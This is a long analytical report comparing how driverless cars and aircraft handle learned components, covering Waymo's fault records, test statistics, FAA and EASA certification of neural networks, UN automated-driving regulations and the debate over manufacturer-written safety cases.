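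A stopped driverless car can be dangerous without causing a crash. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) mentions a report that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in federal data. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials in California can now order a company to get its cars out of an area within two minutes. That deadline may be hard to meet when a car is waiting for an answer from busy staff.

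### How these errors differ from human ones

Because the cars share software, they make the same mistakes, as when seven Waymos drove between the cones on 18 May. Human drivers sometimes follow one another into a closed lane too, but one driver's mistake is weaker evidence that the next driver will make it.

A software fault also persists until someone corrects it. For seven weeks, police cited Waymos for passing school buses, and fining one car did not change how the others drove. But a correction that works reaches every car within days, whereas no authority could retrain every human driver in a city in under two weeks.

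The reported errors cluster in unusual scenes, such as floods, construction sites and police operations, partly because investigators pay more attention to strange behaviour than to ordinary rear-end crashes. But Waymo's cars also kept driving into closed lanes, even though they handle busy intersections far better than people do. A person who can drive safely through a busy intersection can nearly always understand what a row of cones means.

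Human drivers get worse when they are tired, drunk or distracted. Driverless cars are never any of these and, as one would expect, have far fewer intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The school-bus fault began with a software release, and a police officer checking for signs of impaired driving would not have noticed anything wrong beforehand.

These cases suggest that a test adequate for people may reveal little about a machine. A human driving test can leave out closed freeways because examiners can assume that anyone who passes will understand them.

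### Could proof, testing or voting have caught them?

| Error | Proof | Test battery | Vote among versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on past a stopped school bus | Yes, if the car correctly perceives the bus and its signals | Yes, if the test lasts until the lights go out and includes vehicles the car might be blocking | Only if most versions predict traffic differently |
| Entering a closed lane | Only if the car recognises the closure | Yes, for layouts like those in the battery | Only if most versions use other information, such as a list of planned closures |
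| Passing a traffic break | Only if someone has written a rule against it | Only if someone has thought of the scenario | Unlikely, if the rule is missing from the shared requirements |
| Driving into a flood | Yes, if the rule is to stop for any water that may be too deep | Yes, if the battery includes floods on fast roads | Unlikely, if all versions have the same rule |
| Forgetting a hidden officer's signal | Yes, if the car understood the signal and the rule is to obey it until released | Yes, if something hides the officer during the test | Only if most versions remember the signal |
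| Blocking dark intersections | Not with a proof about a single car | Yes, if the test includes the whole fleet and its staff | No, if all versions wait for the same staff |

Proof is most promising where the car perceives the scene correctly but makes the wrong decision. In the school bus case, engineers could try to prove that the car never moves while its perception system reports flashing red lights on a stopped bus. A real car may need exceptions to this rule, for example to make way for an ambulance. The fault came from such an exception, and a proof would have caught it only if the specification ranked the two duties correctly. The traffic break is harder to address, because a monitor that checks only distances would have allowed the manoeuvre as long as the shoulder was clear.

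Test batteries could have caught almost all of these errors once someone had thought of the scenario. Waymo knew about freeway construction after May, but its cars still entered closed lanes at least 11 more times in the autumn. A battery can easily confirm that a car now handles the closures it got wrong before. But to show with 95% confidence that the car wrongly enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, the car would have to pass about 3,000 without an error, and they would have to be as varied as the closures it meets on the road.

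A vote among copies of the same software would not have caught the school-bus fault, because every copy would have shared it, but comparison with an older release might have. The fault appeared only with the August update, so the previous release would probably have stayed behind the bus. Running both releases on recorded traffic could have exposed the difference before any passenger rode with the new one, provided that the recordings included similar encounters with school buses and engineers could pick out the dangerous disagreements from the many harmless ones.

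### Better on average, or no new kinds of harm

By the first standard, a driverless car is safe enough if it harms fewer people than human drivers do. On ordinary streets, Waymo's cars meet this standard by a wide margin for injuries. They had 55 fewer serious crashes than expected of human drivers, or one fewer for every 4.9 million miles. A new kind of error would cancel this benefit only if it caused a serious crash about every 4.9 million miles, and nothing in the recall reports suggests that one does. A sober, attentive driver is a harder comparison. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its collision tests, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. To match Waymo's cars, they would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's.

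The second standard is that the cars must not add avoidable harm of a kind that people seldom cause, mainly because an average does not show who bears the risk. Preventing crashes elsewhere does not help a road worker killed by a driverless car behind a row of cones. The lack of injuries so far is also weak evidence of safety. Even if each incursion counts as a separate trial, eleven without a collision show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 24% end in one.

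A standard that allows no mistakes would ban useful technology if taken literally. Early airbags killed some children while saving many more people, and manufacturers redesigned them instead of removing them. Any controller that replaces human drivers will make some mistakes of its own, and keeping it off the road until it makes none would leave people exposed to the human mistakes it prevents.

The standard is workable because it covers only avoidable faults. A company cannot avoid a fault it has no way of foreseeing, but once it knows that its cars enter closed lanes, it can keep them off freeways until it has a working fix. It therefore makes sense to use the average to decide whether the cars may operate at all, and the stricter standard to decide what happens after a fault appears. Waymo and California have both acted roughly in this way. Waymo looked at how often human drivers illegally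 pass school buses, then went ahead with its recall over the same problem. California closed the freeways to the cars but left them on the streets where their record is good.

Restrictions also have a drawback, because some passengers will now take the freeway with a human driver. We don't know whether this makes them safer, since Waymo has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a comparison with human drivers.

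## What regulators have approved so far

An aviation regulator must approve a learned component before anyone flies with it. The best-documented approval so far is for a function whose failure would do little harm.

### A network that suggests a cruising altitude

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests to pilots how high to fly, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company chose a function at assurance level D so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs without putting anyone at serious risk.

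Collins first sent the FAA a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

- the network's design, its purpose and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings
- test results on accuracy, reliability and the requirements of the advisory function

The FAA and Collins then recorded their agreement in an issue paper, a document that sets out how one applicant can meet the rules where the usual methods do not fit. Being only a small part of a larger program did not reduce the requirements on the network. The issue paper approves a way of showing compliance that Collins can use under several FAA equipment standards, but it does not itself permit installing the function in a particular aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not give the network's error rate.

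The level is low because a pilot can check each suggestion. The pilot has minutes to compare a poor suggestion with the flight plan and the fuel figures, and must ask air traffic control before changing altitude. An error would probably waste fuel or create some extra work. VerticalCAS also only advises a pilot, but that pilot has seconds to act and usually has no better information.

An assumption about pilots can also be wrong. Software on the 737 MAX caused two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of that software as a "major" failure, which corresponds to level C, only one step above the cruise-level function. It chose this rating partly because it expected pilots to recognise and counter the activation quickly.

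DO-178C also does not require developers at Level D to trace code to a detailed design or to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, which are two of the hardest problems with networks. The approval therefore shows that a network can meet the lightest set of requirements, but does not show how one could meet the stricter ones.

### What the FAA wants to know about a network

The FAA works from individual applications and plans to write general rules later. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service, and starts with learned AI. The MAA (2025), Britain's military aviation regulator, similarly recommends fixed models within a defined operational design domain.

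The FAA has told industry in meetings that it expects developers to set requirements and supply evidence for six characteristics. VerticalCAS can illustrate them.

| Characteristic | What it would mean for VerticalCAS |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the networks match the table (their advisories agree 94.9% of the time) |
| Behaviour | What they advise inside the range of the table, and outside it, such as for an intruder 9,000 feet above |
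| Expected error | How far the scores are likely to be off in new encounters |
| Level of confidence | How statistically certain that estimate is |
| Sensitivity | How much the scores change if the altitude changes by a few feet |
| Data completeness | Whether the grid covers every valid combination of inputs |

All six describe the finished network. A developer could follow an excellent process and still fail to meet a requirement on one of them.

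### The traffic detector that Europe has yet to approve

Daedalean, a Swiss company, has applied for approval of a more demanding system, which uses cameras and a neural network to detect other aircraft and warn the pilot. According to AOPA, the American pilots' association, the version for aeroplanes, PilotEye, supplements existing traffic-avoidance systems and can also spot birds, gliders and parachutes, which often carry no transponder. AIN (2025) reported in June that Daedalean was seeking level C approval from both the FAA and EASA, had completed two of four audits, and expected to finish by the end of the year.

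That date passed, and in October 2025 AOPA wrote that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. In January 2026, Destinus (2026) announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. There is no sign of an approval since. EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work lists guidance, a proposed rule and research projects, but no approved product. Another candidate for approval was a system that warns pilots when they are about to overrun a runway. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected this to come before traffic detection.

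The delay is weak evidence about the detector itself, because EASA was writing its requirements while the company was trying to meet them. A change of owner may also have slowed the work.

### Europe's limit at level C

EASA began with general guidance and then invited applications. In its March 2024 concept paper (issue 02), EASA says it will initially accept only applications whose learned parts are not at level A or B, because operators have little experience with such systems and nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the requirements for the highest levels. The limit is lower, at level D, for networks that learn from unlabelled data.

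The limit roughly matches what testing can show. Software has no official failure rate, but one can apply the maximum failure rate allowed for each severity of failure to a learned function as a whole, then use the 3/r rule to estimate how much failure-free testing it would need.

| Level | Tolerable rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence | EASA's initial position, if the network learned from labelled data |
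|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Accepts applications |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Accepts applications |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Refuses |
| A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | Refuses |

A hundred aircraft flying day and night would log the test hours needed for level C in four months, but would need 34 years for level B. If the evidence has to come mainly from tests, level C is therefore about the highest level a developer can reach. This argument supports the same boundary as EASA's, although EASA does not use it.

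A separate scale describes how much authority the system has. At AI level 1, it assists a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At level 2, it can act automatically while a person oversees it and can override it. At level 3, it has full authority, with a person watching remotely or not at all. The cruise-level function would be at level 1. VerticalCAS would be too as long as a pilot flies the manoeuvre, so a system with little authority can still cause great harm.

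### The proposed European rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They are partly a response to the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires aviation rules to take account of its requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its replies. A planned second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular fields such as aircraft design.

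In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it is limiting how critical AI systems may be at first and forbidding safety-related ones to keep learning in service. Developers may retrain a model on the ground and install it through a controlled change. They must also choose measurable performance indicators and monitor them after installation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical situations. It also considers AI systems unsuitable for such use if nobody can follow their reasoning.

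The pilots' first objection is to AI level 2, where the system acts on its own until someone stops it. EASA warns that having a person in the loop is not enough unless that person has training, clear alerts and a realistic chance to intervene. The 737 MAX crashes support that warning. But a ban on all automatic action would also exclude functions like the F-16's ground collision avoidance, which acts when the pilot has failed to.

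Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. It is a proposal for consultation and has no legal force. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems that reason from stored knowledge. It also covers AI level 3 for the first time, including operations with no human user present.

Aviation certification traditionally considers only what happens when a system fails. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes a proposal in issue 03 that would let a system qualify for an assurance level one step lower if it demonstrably makes flying safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, there would be a minimum level, and an EASA board would decide each case. Systems could also run in "shadow operations" to collect data from real flights. A traffic detector that picks up gliders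 other equipment misses would be an obvious candidate, though someone would still have to measure how often its false alarms distract pilots.

### A standard still in draft

Developers in Europe and North America would prefer a single standard, as they have with DO-178C, and ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to provide it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first release will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. They expected the release in mid-2026, but it has not yet appeared.

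The draft adds a second development cycle to the usual one. In the first, developers define requirements, prepare data, and train and check the model. In the second, they turn the model into software or hardware for the aircraft and test it there. They then have to show that the installed model still performs like the trained one, because rounding and other differences between the training computer and the aircraft's computer can affect its performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that developers can check this only after integrating the model into the larger system.

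EASA fears that the draft will come too late to support the European rules. The FAA objects that it concentrates on how developers build the model and gives too little attention to how the finished model behaves. For neural networks, I think the FAA has the better argument. Reviewers can read ordinary code, but nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading 26,406 weights, so the development process needs to end with a stronger check of the finished model.

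### Credit for proofs, tests and redundancy

A supplement to DO-178C lets developers of ordinary airborne software replace some tests with mathematical proofs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that formal methods and run-time monitors for neural networks are still "being explored as acceptable means of compliance". A developer who proved a property of an ACAS Xu network could offer the proof as evidence, but would have to negotiate with the regulator how much it counts.

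Tests carry most of the weight. EASA requires developers to measure performance on data kept separate from training, to test the network with disturbed inputs, and to put a number on how well its results carry over to new inputs. The simplest such bound uses n independent test examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. That is useful for a network that is wrong 2% of the time, but far too coarse to show that a network is wrong only once in 100,000 images. For such rare errors, developers have to rely on the 3/r rule and an error-free test. EASA also commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, on practical ways to meet its requirements.

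The European guidance is strictest about redundancy. In conventional aircraft design, a function whose failure would be catastrophic can consist of two independent parts developed to level B instead of one developed to level A. EASA allows no such reduction inside an AI constituent, its term for a model plus the software that prepares the model's inputs and handles its outputs, so three different networks that vote would each need the full level. In the voting experiments, the networks shared many of their errors, which supports this caution.

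### Common-cause failure in industrial plants

Nuclear regulators had to decide how much to trust redundant software long before anyone proposed a neural network for a reactor. Since 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has asked applicants to analyse each accident as if a shared fault had disabled all copies of a digital protection system at once. If the plant could not cope, it needs another way to do the same job that is unlikely to have the same fault. This can be simpler equipment, or an operator if there is enough time to act. In 2023, the commission also agreed to consider arguments based on how likely the shared failure is and how much risk it adds.

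This approach would suit learned controllers well because designers assume that all three networks fail together, so they don't have to estimate how often that happens. The designer of an aircraft that finds the runway with neural networks would have to show that it can still land safely after all the networks have failed in the same way.

Chemical plants and refineries more often put a number on shared failures. Engineers assume that a fraction β of a sensor's dangerous failures affects all the sensors in a group at once. If each sensor fails undetected λ times a year on average, and technicians test it every T years, the probability that two-out-of-three voting fails when needed is roughly

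((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

Suppose λ is 0.02 and T is one year. A single sensor then fails on 1% of the occasions when the plant needs it.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Probability that the vote fails | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 25 times |
| 5% | 0.09% | 12 times |
| 40% | 0.41% | 2.4 times |

Engineers typically use a β between 1% and 10% for hardware. The last row is closer to the correlations that researchers have measured between learned models, which were mostly between 0.24 and 0.56. A plant designer who assumed the same β for three networks as for three pressure sensors would greatly overestimate the benefit of voting.

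The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, advises against using AI to correct faults except at the lowest of its four safety levels. A newer standard, ISO 22440, is meant to cover AI and functional safety more fully, but ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, listed it as a draft in June 2026.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Car regulators have gone much further than aviation regulators. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems, which do all the driving within the conditions they are designed for. One is a UN Regulation, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator intervenes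 afterwards.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the main duties in the second text, and the first follows the same approach:

- The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning set procedures and responsibilities for finding hazards, making decisions about them and handling changes. Auditors check whether the company follows them.
- It must write a safety case to show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task.
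- It must support the case with virtual, track and road tests, and show that the test methods, including any simulator, are credible.
- After sale, it must monitor the vehicles and report on their safety.

In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). UN Regulation 157, by contrast, gives a formula for determining which cut-ins a car must handle without a collision. Fixed tests suit its narrow task of keeping to a lane on a motorway, but a system that drives through a city meets too many kinds of situation for a list of tests to represent them.

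The negotiators also faced the specification problem. In May, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the new definition would require a car to respond to insects. The negotiators postponed the question to July. With a safety case, the manufacturer settles many such questions, and the authority then has to judge whether the answers are reasonable.

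The texts also allow national differences. China's representative announced a national regulation with more detailed requirements, and the United States planned to publish the global text for public comment. Countries that accept a global regulation still have to put it into their own law.

### Who should make the case for safety

Critics of safety cases object that the manufacturer is arguing for the safety of its own product. Nancy Leveson, who ran the voting experiment with John Knight, argued in 2011 that people trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. The manufacturer also knows its product far better than the authority does, and can hide a weak assumption in thousands of pages.

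The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk. He recommended making safety cases shorter and better rather than abolishing them.

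Defenders of safety cases reply that fixed tests cannot cover an open road, and that a maker can tune a network to whatever the authority tests. Volkswagen did something similar with ordinary software that detected the official emissions test and reduced its diesel cars' emissions only during the test. With a safety case, the maker must at least explain why its tests are enough, and an investigator can later compare that explanation with what happened.

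Even under aviation's detailed rules, the manufacturer still has influence. Boeing's own engineers assessed the hazard of the 737 MAX software, and their rating affected how closely anyone examined it.

Both sides are right about the method they criticise, so it matters a great deal whether the authority can challenge the safety case. It needs engineers who can examine a simulator, ask for the failed tests, and run surprise tests. But under the agreement behind the UN Regulation, countries recognise each other's approvals, and a manufacturer can usually choose where to apply. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it, so one lenient authority could let a system with a poor safety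 case into many countries.

Regulators can find errors in a safety case before anyone gets hurt if they require companies to report traffic violations by cars in service, as well as crashes. Crash reports did not reveal that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses. A safety case that claimed the cars always stop for school buses would have looked sound until somebody reported the violations.

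Aviation researchers are also studying safety arguments. In work for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues tested an approach called Overarching Properties on a system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. Developers have to argue that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system shows this behaviour, and that anything else it does is harmless. They must state the premises of each argument so that a reviewer can challenge each one. The third claim is particularly hard to support for a neural network, because nobody can separate the weights that produce the wanted behaviour from those that might produce something else.

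### Why cars and aircraft get different rules

Aviation and car regulators treat learned components differently, for practical reasons. Aviation regulators judge each component by the harm it could do, and so far accept none more critical than design assurance level C. Car regulators judge the whole vehicle, and have allowed learned perception in systems whose errors can kill.

A driverless car replaces a human driver, so it saves lives if it drives more safely, even if it sometimes makes strange mistakes. Airliners are already so safe that a new component can improve their safety only slightly but could reduce it a lot. Aircraft makers can also often do without a network. Collins, for example, had a conventional algorithm for the cruise level and replaced it with a network to save computation, but nobody has written a conventional program that recognises pedestrians well enough for city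 driving.

Evidence also accumulates faster for cars than for aircraft. Waymo's fleet has driven almost far enough for a first comparison with human drivers on deaths, but no airline fleet will fly 3 billion hours with one version of a network. A car can also usually stop if its software can't interpret its surroundings, while an aircraft in flight can't.

The two industries also treat changes differently. Driverless cars may get new software every few weeks, so car regulators need reports from the road to find out whether an update made things worse. In aviation, EASA expects a developer who adapts a trained network to a new task to go through all 15 of its requirements on training again. Even if an unchanged network is used at another airport, the developer has to show again that its performance carries over to the new conditions.
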